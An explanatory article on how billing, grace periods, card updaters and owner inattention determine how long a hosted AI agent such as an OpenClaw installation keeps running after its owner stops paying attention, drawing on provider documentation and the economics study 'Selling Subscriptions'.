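# How long unpaid or auto-renewing cloud accounts keep running

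## What has to be paid for a hosted agent to keep running?

A hosted agent is a program that uses an AI model to act on its own and runs on a computer its owner rents from a provider. Once installed, it can answer messages, run scheduled jobs and call the model at any hour, even when the owner is away and their own laptop is off. The owner usually has to pay at least two companies, one for the computer and one for access to the model. Each has its own rules for what happens when a charge fails, so how long an agent keeps running after its owner stops paying attention depends mostly on billing.

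One example is OpenClaw, a program for running agents of this kind. OpenClaw's *Linux server*, an undated installation page, describes a setup in which a central process, the gateway, runs on the rented server, where the agent's state and files are also kept. The owner connects from a phone or laptop to check on the agent or give it instructions, then disconnects. The standard installation registers the gateway as a background service, which the operating system restarts about five seconds after it exits, so nobody has to restart it after a crash.

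### The parts, and which of them stop the agent

Everything else is on the server. OpenClaw's installation guide for the hosting company DigitalOcean, titled *DigitalOcean*, uses a server with 1 GB of memory that costs about $6 a month. If the provider powers the server down, the agent stops mid-task. It can't restart automatically because the operating system that would restart it is also off.

The model service is the other part whose loss stops the agent at once. It is a company's paid interface through which the agent sends text to an AI model and receives the output. The same guide recommends remote models such as Claude and GPT because a model does not fit in 1 GB of memory. If the model service starts rejecting requests, the server still looks healthy, the gateway stays up and messages still arrive, but the agent cannot produce a reply. An owner could avoid this dependence by renting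 a machine big enough to run an open model, but that costs far more. The cheapest on-demand server with a graphics processor in DigitalOcean's *Droplet Pricing*, a page verified on 17 November 2026, costs $0.76 an hour, or about $555 for a month of continuous running.

Storage usually isn't billed separately. OpenClaw keeps its settings, model service credentials, session records and the agent's memory files on the server's disk, where they survive a reboot. Backups stored elsewhere can lapse without affecting the running agent. An agent that keeps its working memory in a separate storage product is more vulnerable to a missed payment. DigitalOcean's *Late Payments*, last edited on 28 May 2026, warns that overdue customers may in certain cases lose access to Spaces, the company's file storage, while their servers are still running.

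A hosted agent can keep running without a domain name or a messaging account. Vultr's *How to Deploy OpenClaw*, another host's guide, assumes a web address of the form openclaw.example.com, but in OpenClaw's own guide the user connects to the gateway through an encrypted tunnel and needs no domain. freeCodeCamp's *How to Deploy Your Own 24x7 AI Agent using OpenClaw* notes that an agent on Telegram or Discord needs a server that is always online, but the server keeps running if the chat account lapses. An agent that only answers messages then sits idle. One with scheduled jobs continues to run them, and its owner has lost the easiest way to notice that it is still running.

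### Four ways of paying

Server providers commonly use postpaid billing, which means they charge customers after the usage. DigitalOcean invoices on the first day of each month for the previous month's usage and charges the customer's stored card, whose details it keeps so that it can charge again without asking. If that card fails, the company tries any other payment method on file. DigitalOcean's *How to Pay Your Bill*, verified on 20 November 2026, adds that a customer with no payment history may be charged mid-month, once the balance reaches a set amount ($25 on the lowest tier). Because the usage has already happened, a failed charge leaves a debt, and the provider has to decide how long to tolerate it.

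Model services more often require prepayment, which leaves no unpaid debt and so no grace period. OpenAI puts new API customers on prepaid billing, with a minimum purchase of $5 and a default of $10. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* describes the same system, in which usage draws down credits and the customer can no longer call the model once they run out. DigitalOcean sells both servers and model access, and bills them differently. Under its *Serverless Inference — Prepayment Terms*, which override its ordinary postpaid rule, it blocks new model requests as soon as the available balance is zero or negative.

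Auto-reload buys more credits with the stored card whenever the balance falls to a threshold, which makes a prepaid balance work much like a subscription with no end date. OpenAI and DigitalOcean both turn it on by default during a purchase, while Anthropic has the customer set it up. An owner who clicked through the purchase page without reading it may have agreed to charges that continue indefinitely.

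However, Anthropic invoices some organisations monthly in arrears, by arrangement with its sales team. Even a prepaid service can leave a customer owing money. bunny.net's *Negative balance* describes one that keeps charging for usage after the customer's balance has run out.

A fixed subscription costs the same each period and covers use up to a limit. On the paid Claude plans, Anthropic resets one limit every five hours and another every week, and customers can enable extra credits at the standard usage rates to continue past a limit. Without extra credits, an agent would pause at a limit and resume after the reset, until a subscription renewal failed.

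A free plan has no payment that can fail, so the agent runs until the provider's rules stop it. OpenClaw lists Oracle's Always Free tier, which offers up to four processor cores and 24 GB of memory, far more than the $6 machine. A free trial, by contrast, has a fixed end date. Microsoft gives new customers of Azure, its cloud platform, 30 days to use their trial credit.

### From active to deleted

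Providers name the stages of non-payment differently, but the stages are similar. The table is based on DigitalOcean's page of May 2026 and Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, an undated page from around 2024.

| State of the account | What the provider does | Does the agent run? |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Collects its charges normally | Yes |
| Past due | DigitalOcean emails the owner and blocks new servers but leaves existing ones on; Microsoft leaves all operations available | Yes |
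| Suspended (Microsoft: "disabled") | DigitalOcean powers the servers down; Microsoft releases the machines and makes storage read-only | No |
| Closed (Microsoft: "expired") | Microsoft treats the subscription as cancelled but allows the owner to reactivate it | No |
| Deleted | Erases the servers and data for good | No |

Microsoft also takes services offline in a "warned" state, just before the "disabled" state. DigitalOcean deletes the servers but not necessarily the account. The owner can still pay the debt and regain access, but has to rebuild what was on the servers.

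A hosted agent keeps running while its account is past due and stops when the account is suspended. The grace period is the time from the first failed charge until the services stop, and the retention period is the time from then until the data is permanently deleted. The longer periods that providers publish tend to be retention periods. Microsoft, for instance, keeps a disabled subscription for 1 to 90 days before deleting it, but an unpaid server is off during that time and only its data is kept. DigitalOcean publishes no fixed length for either period and says that the timing depends on the account.

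When a customer pays off the debt after a suspension, DigitalOcean restores the account, but the servers stay off until somebody turns them on by hand, according to its *I've paid my bill so why aren't my services online?* (2024). A late payment by an accountant or a relative therefore does not restart the agent by itself. A lapse in model credits is easier to fix, because DigitalOcean restores model access as soon as a payment goes through. If the gateway has kept running, its next request should succeed.

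A continuing bill does not prove that the agent is still running. DigitalOcean charges for a server even while it is switched off, because the hardware remains reserved, and keeps charging until the customer destroys the server.

### Three kinds of absent owner

An account is dormant when its owner no longer signs in, even if its programs still run. The owner's reason for no longer signing in affects what happens after a charge fails.

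Some owners have forgotten the agent or lost interest in it, but they still receive the provider's warning emails and could sign in and pay. A failed charge reminds them of the agent and may lead them to pay to keep it running or to shut it down.

Other owners may have lost access because they mislaid the password or the phone that generates login codes, or because the account belongs to an employer they have left. Their card can keep working, so the charges continue as they would for the inattentive owner. But if a payment fails and the account becomes overdue, DigitalOcean requires the owner to log in and pay, which they can't do until they persuade the company's support staff to restore access. They also can't easily turn the agent off, and may have to ask their bank to stop the card.

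An owner who has died cannot respond to a warning or replace a card. The charges can continue for as long as the bank approves them, which often depends on when somebody tells the bank about the death. After that, heirs may find the cloud account or never learn that it existed.

While the charges succeed, a provider has little information to tell these people apart, because each has a paid-up account with no recent sign-ins.

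### The first failure sets the running time

The running time of an agent is the time from its owner's last attention to the agent's last action. An agent needs all of its essential services at once, so its running time depends on whichever of them fails first. For each essential service *i*, let *F* be the time until the first charge that fails and stays unpaid, and *G* the grace period that follows. Then:

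running time = the smallest value of (*Fᵢ* + *Gᵢ*) among the essential services

For a postpaid server, *F* depends on the card, and *G* depends on how long the provider keeps the server running after a charge fails. Prepaid credits without auto-reload involve no later charge that could fail, so *F* is the time until the balance runs out or expires, and *G* is zero. With auto-reload, *F* again depends on the card, and the balance left when a reload fails provides a short, prepaid grace period.

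The result is an upper limit on how long the agent can run, because a full disk, a faulty update or a change in the model service's interface can stop it even when all its bills are paid.

DigitalOcean's *How to Manage Serverless Inference Prepayment*, verified on 1 October 2026, gives an example of one service stopping before another. A customer prepays $500 into a general account balance, then spends $100 on model use and $250 on servers, leaving $150. If further server charges use up the rest, DigitalOcean cuts off model access but keeps the servers running and adds their cost to the monthly invoice. An agent on that account would lose its model because of its own server charges. DigitalOcean also offers a separate balance that only its AI products can draw on, which avoids the problem.

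### A small agent, with prices

Suppose an owner sets up an agent on a 1 GB DigitalOcean server on 1 March and never looks at it again. The server costs $6.00 a month, according to DigitalOcean's *Simple, predictable pricing for virtual machines*, an undated price list that announces a billing change for 1 January 2026. The next size down costs $4 and the next size up $12. Prices elsewhere are similar but have changed. Hetzner, a German host, raised the monthly price of its CX23 server from €3.99 to €5.49 for new orders from 15 June 2026, according to webhosting.today's *Hetzner's price increases reached 209%* (2026). Model costs are harder to estimate because they depend on usage, according to DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing*. This example assumes that the agent's model usage costs $0.50 a day and excludes taxes.

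If the owner buys $10 of model credit and turns auto-reload off, the credit lasts 20 days and the agent stops on 21 March. DigitalOcean still charges the card $6 for the server on 1 April and again in May, and both charges succeed. The server could keep running for years after the agent has stopped.

Now suppose the owner leaves auto-reload on, set to add $10 whenever the balance falls to $5. The agent costs about $21 a month in total and runs for as long as the card works. When the card stops working, the model balance will be between $5 and $15, enough for 10 to 30 days. When the balance reaches $5, the reload fails, DigitalOcean switches auto-reload off, and the remaining $5 pays for ten more days. The server charge fails on the first day of the next month, which starts the grace period.

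Either the model or the server can stop first. If the card fails on the 2nd of a month with $5 left, the model stops around the 12th, more than two weeks before DigitalOcean tries to collect for the server. If the card fails on the last day of a month with $15 left, the server's charge fails the next morning, and the agent runs for its full 30 days only if DigitalOcean keeps the server on for about 29 days after the missed payment. (A company that sells both services might also refuse model access to a customer with an overdue server bill, which would stop the agent sooner.) If a busier agent spends $5 a day on the model, a balance of $5 to $15 lasts one to three days after the card fails, and the model will almost always stop first.

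## Does an expired card stop the charges?

An expired card often does not stop the charges. Visa and Mastercard each run a card updater, which sends a replacement card's new number or expiry date to merchants that store the old one. When the update gets through, the server host and the model service charge the new card automatically. Mastercard tells cardholders in its privacy notice that it can give a merchant their new details without any action on their part.

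The update can fail at several points, though. The bank that issued the card has to report the change, and the merchant has to obtain it, usually through its own bank (the acquirer). A hosted agent usually depends on two merchants, so the update has to reach both.

### What the bank reports

When a card expires, its replacement usually has the same number. Visa's *VAU Issuer Services*, an undated guide for banks that use Visa Account Updater, describes a routine reissue as changing only the expiry date. Cards that are lost, stolen or upgraded by the customer get new numbers. After an ordinary expiry, then, a merchant with the old card on file needs only the new date.

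Participating banks must report a change within two business days. They may report it only once they can approve charges made with the new details. Whether the charges continue or end depends on which message the bank sends.

| What the bank reports | What the merchant receives | Can the merchant keep charging? |
|---|---|---|
| New expiry date | The new date | Yes, on the same number |
| New card number | The new number | Yes, on the new number |
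| Closed account | Notice that the account has closed | No, it needs another payment method |
| "Contact cardholder" | Advice to ask the customer, with no new details | Only if the customer replies or the old details still work |
| Cardholder opt-out | No update | Only while the old details still work |

The "contact cardholder" message has little effect on a customer who reads their email. If the customer has died or changed address, the message will probably end the charges, just as a closed account would.

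### From the bank to the merchant's records

The older version of the service works in batches. Mastercard (2020) describes the route for its own updater, Automatic Billing Updater:

1. The issuer sends its account changes to Mastercard's database.
2. The merchant sends the card details it has stored to its acquirer, before it tries to charge them.
3. The acquirer forwards the inquiry to Mastercard.
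4. Mastercard compares the stored details with the changes that issuers have reported and returns the results.
5. The acquirer passes the results to the merchant.
6. The merchant changes its records and charges the card.

Visa's batch version is much the same. According to a Visa flyer (2017), acquirers forward the results within two business days, and merchants must update their records before requesting payment.

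New card details can take about a week to reach a merchant. Suppose a bank's new details go live on a Monday. The bank has until Wednesday to report them. If the merchant sends its inquiry on Thursday, the reply may not arrive until the following Monday. This delay will rarely affect a server host that bills once a month and sends an inquiry before each invoice. A model service with auto-reload may charge a busy agent's card several times a month, so one of its charges is more likely to occur during the delay. The risk is greatest when a bank cancels a stolen card at once. Before a routine expiry, the bank can send the replacement early, while the old details still work.

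Real-time updating removes most of the delay. Visa offers a version that looks for new details while processing the charge, so the merchant doesn't have to send a separate inquiry first. Mastercard lets merchants subscribe to a stored card and notifies them as soon as it processes a change. Merchants can also look up a card whenever they like, and Mastercard's *Automatic Billing Updater* recommends doing so after a decline, before trying the charge again. A failed charge may therefore lead the merchant to the new card.

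Visa keeps updates in its database for four years. According to its *FAQ & Support*, Mastercard may delete a merchant's subscription if the card expired more than 13 months ago and the issuer never reported an update.

Visa can sometimes fill in a new expiry date that the bank failed to report. In the Americas and in a region that includes the Middle East and Africa, it looks for an approved chip payment that the customer made in a shop using a valid new date, then copies that date to its updater and to stored tokens. This can keep payments going when the owner has forgotten the agent but still uses the card to buy groceries. It can't do so after the owner's death, when nobody uses the replacement card in a shop.

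### Network tokens

A merchant can store a network token instead of the card number. The token is a substitute number that the card network creates and links to the customer's card. When the merchant charges the token, the network matches it to the card. If the bank replaces the card, the network can link the same token to the new card.

With an updater, the merchant has to receive the new card details and change its records, while with a token the network makes the change and the merchant's records stay the same. Both methods depend on the issuer to report the replacement card. Visa's token service can take the new number or expiry date automatically from the updates that banks send to Visa Account Updater.

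Phone wallets use similar substitutes, and banks handle them differently. Customers of the Australian bank Suncorp don't have to add a replacement card to Google Pay and can keep paying before it arrives, according to the bank's *My card has expired and I received a new one*. At NatWest International, the old card becomes inactive in Google Pay on its expiry date and the customer has to add the new one, according to the bank's *When my card expires will I need to set up my new*. Neither bank is describing cloud bills, but a merchant that stores tokens still can't assume that every token will survive a card's expiry.

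A token can also stop working sooner than a card number would. An issuer may delete it because of fraud, a lost card or a closed account. *Visa response code reclassification* (Yemi-Olatunji, 2026), a notice for merchants that use the payment company Checkout.com, says that every later attempt to charge the token will fail. A lost card might therefore end the charges at a merchant that stores a token, while a merchant that stores the card number would have received the new number from an updater.

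Account updaters and network tokens only partly back each other up. Visa's real-time updater doesn't apply to charges that already use a token, according to Checkout.com's *Real-Time Account Updater response codes*. Mastercard doesn't send subscription notices for its network tokens.

### Where the update fails

#### Banks and merchants that do not take part

Participation in automatic card updates varies by country. Visa reports that it is highest in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Italy and Greece, but gives no percentages. Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, automatically updates most American Express, Visa, Mastercard and Discover cards issued in the United States. Elsewhere, support varies by country, according to Stripe's *How cards work*, and a merchant can't tell in advance which cards will update.

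Merchants may also have to sign up for card updates. Mastercard sends updates only to registered merchants. PayPal leaves its updater off until a business asks for it, according to PayPal's *Account Updater*. Recurly, which sells subscription-billing software, requires businesses to be in the United States and does not submit one-time charges, according to its own *Account Updater*.

The rule on one-time charges could matter for auto-reload, because each reload is a separate purchase with no fixed date. Visa's real-time updater accepts charges to stored cards as well as regular subscriptions, so a reload should qualify if the merchant labels it correctly. It may still not qualify if the acquirer hasn't activated the service or Visa doesn't support it for that type of merchant.

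#### Opt-outs and unopened envelopes

Banks often enrol cardholders in card-updater services automatically. American Banker's *Fraud charges hit replacement cards, frustrating consumers* names several US banks and credit unions that do this and explains how customers can opt out by phone, form or app. An opt-out normally carries over to later replacement cards. Not every bank offers one, and the article mentions customer reports that Bank of America does not let them opt out of Visa's updater. Someone who has forgotten about a $6 server is unlikely to have opted out to stop its charges.

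The same article describes Chase customers whose unauthorised charges continued on their replacement cards. One saw a new charge before the replacement had arrived. These are a few complaints from Reddit and newsletters, so they can't show how often updates succeed, but they suggest that an update can go through before the customer receives the new card.

For other cards, the update may depend on the customer activating the replacement. Stripe, which also provides cards for businesses to issue, requires people to activate replacement cards before use. Visa lets a bank report a new card's details only once the bank can approve charges on it. If a bank waits for activation, an absent owner could block the update by not activating the new card.

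A bank can send a "stop advice" that prevents one merchant from receiving the new card details, but that merchant can keep charging the old ones as long as they work. An heir who wants the payments to end also needs the bank to place a stop payment order or close the account.

#### Closed accounts and cards without a replacement

When a bank closes an account without opening another, it has no new details to report, so merchants have to find another way to collect the money.

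PayPal's updater excludes prepaid cards and cards used through Apple Pay or Google Pay. What happens when a virtual card, which exists only as a number for online payments, expires depends on its issuer. If the issuer closes the number, the merchant gets no replacement. An owner who paid with a virtual card to avoid unwanted renewals may have given the agent a fixed end date.

A change of card network can keep a merchant from getting the new card's details, even when the customer's bank account stays open. Some banks move all their cardholders from one network to another, such as from Mastercard to Visa. Checkout.com's *Update stored credentials* notes that Mastercard's automatic service reports a move to Visa as a closed card. Visa's real-time updater does not handle such moves, so a merchant may need the batch version to find the new card.

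#### Banks that ask for the customer

Even when the card details are up to date, a payment can still fail if the bank requires the customer to approve it. Stripe notes that banks, especially in Europe and India, may ask a customer to authenticate a purchase, such as by entering a code from a text message. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists card issuers requiring verification among the most common reasons for a declined payment. An owner who has died can't respond to such a request, and one who has stopped paying attention probably won't.

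Redis, which hosts databases in the cloud, requires customers in at least one region to pay manually every billing cycle, according to its *Credit Card Retry Behavior and Troubleshooting*. For those customers, the card's expiry date hardly matters, because any invoice they ignore goes unpaid.

### Do the main providers use updaters?

Some companies disclose that they use account updater programmes. GoDaddy, which sells domain names and hosting, has enrolled in both Visa's and Mastercard's. When it receives new card details, it updates the customer's payment profile and attempts the charge, according to GoDaddy's *About credit card Account Updater programs*. The evidence for the larger cloud and model companies is less direct.

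Microsoft has the strongest wording of the five. A clause in its standard customer agreement for commercial buyers, reproduced by the contract database Law Insider, has the customer consent to Microsoft's use of payment information from the issuing bank or card network. Microsoft's terms for consumer services contain a similar permission. Its *Payment Service Terms* (2022) are the most explicit, allowing the company to update card numbers and expiry dates through account update programmes to prevent failed payments, but they cover purchases from other sellers through Microsoft's checkout, not Azure. An older agreement that does cover Azure, last updated in March 2019, has no such clause in its payment section. The newer commercial agreement allows Microsoft to use updaters for business customers, but this does not prove that it updates every Azure card.

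In a help page from around 2024, AWS lists an expired or incorrect card first among the common reasons for a declined payment. This suggests that at least some expired cards aren't updated before AWS tries to charge them. AWS may still use a card updater, since many banks don't take part.

Google warns Wallet users that even if their bank automatically updates a card in the app, they may still have to correct the details in their Google Account for online payments. Google Cloud takes its payment methods from a Google payments account, so a Cloud customer could face the same problem. This is only weak evidence, because the Wallet guidance doesn't mention Cloud billing.

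OpenAI and Anthropic disclose less. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* explains what happens when a reload fails but does not mention replacement cards. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company charges subscribers on each renewal date until they cancel. The terms do not name the outside payment processors it uses. They apply to subscriptions such as Claude Pro, but not to the model service that most hosted agents use, which has separate commercial terms.

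A company may use a card updater without mentioning it in its terms. Stripe, for example, attempts updates automatically for the businesses that use it. For most of these providers, the only way to find out whether they use one is to let a stored card expire and see whether the next charge succeeds.

### What the merchant tries after a decline

A company may retry a declined charge. Stripe updates saved cards, emails customers and retries failed payments at chosen times. Redis retries automatically during the first three days of the month, and if the customer adds a new card, it charges any open balance within 24 hours.

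Retrying a failed charge works best when the problem is temporary. If the owner's bank account is empty on the first of the month and their salary arrives on the second, a later attempt may go through. Retrying a charge to a closed account does not help. Retrying an expired card can succeed if the merchant has obtained the new expiration date since the last attempt.

Some merchants stop trying after a charge fails. DigitalOcean switches off auto-reload for model credit after a failed attempt. OpenAI emails the customer after a failed reload and lets the agent use whatever credit remains. OpenAI also lets customers set a monthly limit on automatic purchases. Once purchases reach that limit, reloads stop until the next month, so the agent can run out of credit even if the card works.

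Merchants can also charge another card. On 20 February 2025, AWS added a statement to its customer agreement that it may bill another valid payment method if the primary one fails. AWS's *Customer Agreement* (2026) describes this as a clarification, so the practice may be older than the wording. DigitalOcean first uses any money the customer has prepaid through PayPal, then tries other stored payment methods. The account becomes past due only if none of these can cover the balance.

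Google Cloud lets the customer choose a backup credit or debit card, which *Add, remove, or update a payment method* describes as a safety net. If the bank declines the primary payment method, Google automatically tries the backup.

A second card can add years to an agent's life. Suppose an owner stored one card that expires in March 2027 and another that expires in November 2029, and neither gets an update. If the provider tries both and nothing else goes wrong, it can keep collecting until November 2029. In general, for a service *i* that tries every stored method:

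*Fᵢ* = the latest date on which any stored payment method can still pay for service *i*

This is the *Fᵢ* in the running-time formula. Extra cards help only at the service that stores them. If an owner has three cards at the server host and one at the model service, the agent still stops when the model service's card fails. At a postpaid host, the grace period begins once every stored payment method has failed.

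### How much time does a card provide?

Banks commonly issue cards valid for three to five years. Most owners don't set up an agent on the day they receive a new card, so the card has only part of that period left. If a card is valid for four years and the owner stores it at a random point, it will have two years left on average. One such card in four will expire within a year of being stored.

Unless the account has updated card details or a second card, the card's expiry date limits how long the charges can last. They can end sooner if the card is cancelled after loss, theft or fraud. A dead owner's unused card is more likely to reach its expiry date than one still used for shopping, because regular use exposes a card to those risks.

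How often updates succeed is much harder to establish. Visa lists expired, lost, stolen and closed cards among the causes of decline that its updater can help with, but gives no success rate. In a 2020 flyer, Mastercard promises fewer declines but doesn't say how many. The flyer cites a 2018 survey by the research company Javelin, in which 73% of US consumers switched to another card or payment method after a bank wrongly declined a purchase. Those consumers were trying to buy something, whereas an absent account owner won't switch cards. Stripe comes closest to giving a success rate by claiming to update "most" US cards, but it sells payment processing and so has an interest in the claim. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe also don't say how often banks replace cards. The next section covers more independent evidence from economists, who have measured what happens to subscriptions after a card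 is replaced.

A calculation with made-up success rates shows why the missing number matters. Suppose that every card lasts four years, the first has two years left, and each replacement has the same chance *p* of carrying the charges over. On average the charges survive *p*/(1 − *p*) replacements, so:

average time until the card fails = 2 + 4 × *p*/(1 − *p*) years

If card updates never succeed, an expired card stops the charges after two years on average. The average rises to six years if 50% of updates succeed and to 38 years if 90% do. Almost no agent would run for 38 years, so at that rate something else would stop the agent first and expiry dates would hardly matter.

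The calculation also assumes that each card replacement is independent of the last, which is probably wrong. The bank and merchant are the same each time, so a charge that continues after one expiry is likely to continue after the next. Suppose instead that updates always work for 70% of cards at a given merchant and never work for the rest. Then 30% of the cards would fail at their first expiry, within four years, and the others would continue to be charged until the owner, the bank or the provider stopped the charges.

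A hosted agent needs both of its merchants to receive the updated card details. If each has a 70% chance and the two are independent, both will receive them 49% of the time. If the issuing bank causes most failures, the merchants will tend to succeed or fail together, and the figure will be closer to 70%. It is probably nearer 70% for an owner who pays both bills with the same card, but the agent can still stop if either merchant doesn't use an updater.

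## How long do charges continue when the owner does nothing?

An owner who has lost interest in an agent may keep paying for it for a year or two, if people treat cloud bills as they treat other subscriptions. If the owner has died, the charges can continue until the bank learns of the death or the money runs out. Either can happen within weeks, but in one Michigan case the payments continued for about four years.

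### Subscriptions before and after a new card

Monthly payments look the same whether a customer uses a service every day or has forgotten about it. Replacement cards offer a way to tell these customers apart. When a new card interrupts the payments, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it, so customers who want to keep the service enter their new card details and the others drop out.

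Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) measured how many subscribers drop out in *Selling Subscriptions* (*American Economic Review*). They used records from a large US card network for August 2017 to December 2021. The records show the merchant, date and amount of each transaction and link each replaced card to its successor. From 69 subscription services, they removed those that were too small, too new, sold on long contracts or hard to separate from a merchant's other sales. Ten remained, including entertainment, security, retail and newspaper subscriptions. The paper labels them A to J because the agreement with the card network keeps their names secret.

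A card replacement works as a natural experiment because its timing has little to do with the customer's opinion of the service. In most cases the bank had set the expiry date before the customer signed up. The economists followed customers who received a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up, and counted a customer as cancelled after two months without a payment. The final sample has 635,021 subscriptions, with about two years of data for each.

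In an ordinary month, the ten services lost an average of 2% of the customers they had started with. Around the time a card was replaced, they lost 8% a month for two months. The loss is spread over two months because the data don't show exactly when each customer switched cards. These are percentages of the original group, so the monthly risk for the remaining customers is higher. Once half have left, 2% of the original group is 4% of those who remain.

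| Service | Lost in an ordinary month | Lost in each replacement month | Estimated chance of paying attention in a month | Average months paid | Average months if always attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 9% | 11.1% | 37.0 | 13.7 |
| B | 3% | 12% | 18.0% | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| C | 3% | 5% | 27.1% | 21.8 | 13.7 |
| D | 1% | 8% | 9.0% | 42.0 | 9.4 |
| E | 2% | 5% | 13.1% | 41.9 | 20.3 |
| F | 1% | 9% | 9.3% | 45.2 | 20.0 |
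| G | 3% | 5% | 50.2% | 23.8 | 20.4 |
| H | 1% | 5% | 9.5% | 49.3 | 22.9 |
| I | 1% | 15% | 4.5% | 54.7 | 3.9 |
| J | 4% | 7% | 28.8% | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Mean | 2% | 8% | 18.1% | 34.0 | 13.2 |

The last three columns come from a model explained below, and the last two leave out customers who would never cancel.

About 40% of customers are still paying after two years that include one card replacement, according to a rough estimate that adds up the average losses. The share is around 70% for service H and very low for service J.

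Some customers might have moved the subscription to another card while waiting for a replacement, which would look like a cancellation. To check, Einav and colleagues looked at other spending on the same accounts. The average number of monthly transactions fell from 44.2 to 36.8 in the replacement month and recovered to 42.1 two months later. Purchases of groceries and petrol, which people don't buy by subscription, recovered completely. Most customers therefore kept using the account, although a few may still have moved a single subscription elsewhere. About a fifth of those who stopped paying for at least two months eventually returned to the service.

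### Forgetting, effort and habit

The economists fitted two models to these patterns. Both start with *v*, the value of the service to a customer minus its price, which changes at random from month to month:

*vₜ* = *ρ* × *vₜ₋₁* + *εₜ*

Here *ρ* is the share of last month's value that carries over and *ε* is the random change. Every customer starts with a positive *v*, since otherwise they wouldn't have signed up.

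In the inattention model, a customer who is paying attention cancels as soon as *v* falls below zero. Customers pay attention with probability *λ* in an ordinary month and with certainty in the month their card is replaced. The estimates of *λ* average 18%, and a customer with that probability pays attention once every five to six months on average. Customers pay attention about every two months at service G and about every 22 months at service I.

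In the switching-cost model, customers always pay attention, but acting takes effort, measured as *κ*. In an ordinary month, they cancel only if *v* falls below −*κ*. After a card replacement, entering the new details takes the same effort, so they stay only if *v* is above *κ*. This model fits the data about as well as the inattention model for half the services and slightly worse for the others. However, it needs some very large values of *κ*, which at three services is at least three times a new customer's average benefit beyond the price. Einav and colleagues consider inattention the more likely main cause but say their evidence is circumstantial.

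They then simulated ten years of payments with no card replacements, with and without these obstacles to cancelling. Inattention raised the sellers' revenue by 87% on average (ranging from 14% to 230%), and switching costs raised it by 120% (ranging from 17% to 259%) in a separate model. They concluded that such obstacles roughly double revenue.

For a hosted agent, the number of months matters more than the revenue. In the inattention model, customers who would eventually cancel paid for 34 months on average, but would have paid for only 13 if they had paid attention every month. The difference of about 21 months is an estimate of how much longer they paid than attentive customers would have, and it ranges from 3 months at service G to 51 at service I. Some of those extra months may be worth paying for, because in the model a service can lose its value to a customer and later regain it.

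The economists also assume that every customer of a service has the same chance of noticing the charge in every ordinary month, which makes very long periods of neglect rare in the model. Real customers probably vary more. An owner who has completely forgotten an agent may have almost no chance of noticing it, and attention may fade with time. When the economists let attention change over the life of a subscription, their estimate of the average revenue increase rose from 87% to 189%, largely because of one service. Inertia also had a much larger effect among the 1.4% of customers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that the economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

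In *Discussion*, his slides on the paper, the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain gives three possible reasons people don't cancel. Cancelling may take effort, people may not be paying attention, or they may have grown to like the service. He argues that card data can't easily separate these explanations and that most papers assume the one their authors prefer, but he cites two studies that support inaction as the explanation, one of which he co-wrote.

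The reason matters for an agent too, since an owner who has come to rely on its morning summary isn't neglecting it at all.

Strulov-Shlain also thinks the revenue estimate may be too high. People who know they tend to forget subscriptions may avoid signing up, so a seller that made cancelling easier could gain customers. In a newspaper experiment he ran with Miller and Sahni, fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically. This objection matters less when estimating how long an agent keeps running, because its owner has already signed up.

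### Card updaters in the data

The study's method works only if new cards interrupt payments. If card updaters had carried every subscription over to the new card, replacements would have caused no drop. In the main inattention model, every customer has to make a choice when the card changes, even though some merchants can update the details themselves.

As a test, Einav and colleagues assumed that a customer has only a 75% or 50% chance of facing this choice. The estimated attention in ordinary months barely changed, but the average increase in revenue rose from 87% to 108% and 208%, respectively. If fewer customers had to choose, the same drop in subscriptions means a larger share of those customers didn't want the service. The exact size of this correction is uncertain, as *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2023), a set of slides on an earlier version, gives the two figures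 as 155% and 313%.

The drop also limits how often updaters can have worked at these ten services. For cards replaced a year after sign-up, the average losses imply that about four in five of the remaining subscriptions survived. A subscription could survive because the customer entered the new details or because the merchant received them automatically. After allowing for ordinary cancellations, updaters can have carried over at most about 85% of subscriptions. They may have carried over none, since customers might have entered every new card by hand.

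With four-year cards and the formula from the previous section, an updater success rate between 0% and 85% gives an average of 2 to 25 years before a card fails. This range is too wide to be much use, and the success rate at a cloud provider could be above 85%. The data end in 2021, and updaters may work more often now.

Einav and colleagues also simulated a rule that would make customers actively renew their subscriptions. Renewal every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue from inattention, but renewal every two years would remove only about 8%, because by then most people in the model have noticed the charge and cancelled. An occasional card replacement therefore makes little difference to the average inattentive customer, but an interrupted payment permanently ends the subscription of an owner who would never have looked at it again.

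### Is a cloud bill like a streaming subscription?

The ten services charged monthly and changed their prices little, while a cloud bill can vary with use. An owner who expects to pay $20 will probably notice a charge of $300. But someone used to bills that vary may not notice a small agent that adds $60 to a company's $4,000 monthly server bill.

The study excluded business cards and prepaid cards. A company may be slower to cancel than a person, because the employee who receives the bill often isn't the one who knows what each server does. It may also be quicker, if its accountants check every supplier. The card data doesn't show which effect is larger.

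The owner of a hosted agent also has more chances to notice it, because it usually comes with two separate bills. If the owner had an independent 18% chance of noticing each charge in a given month, the chance of noticing at least one would be 33%. The real advantage is likely smaller, because the same person probably reads or ignores both bills. An agent that messages its owner every morning is also harder to forget than one that only runs a scheduled job in the background.

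DigitalOcean keeps charging for a server that is switched off until the owner destroys it, so an owner who only switches it off may pay for months for an agent that no longer runs.

For these reasons, 21 months is only a starting estimate for an inattentive owner. The range across services, from 3 to 51 months, better reflects the uncertainty.

### When the bank learns of a death

An owner who has died won't notice the charges, so they continue until the stored card becomes invalid and isn't updated, the bank blocks it, or the money or credit behind it runs out.

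Banks usually learn of a death from a relative, an executor or an official record. Companies can also check whether a customer has died using the US Social Security Administration's Death Master File, but it only includes deaths that someone has reported. Once a bank knows, it normally blocks the person's cards.

Good figures on how long a bank usually takes to learn of a customer's death are hard to find. A spouse may call the bank within days, while an estranged family may not know which bank to call. If nobody knows about the death, the bank may not find out for years.

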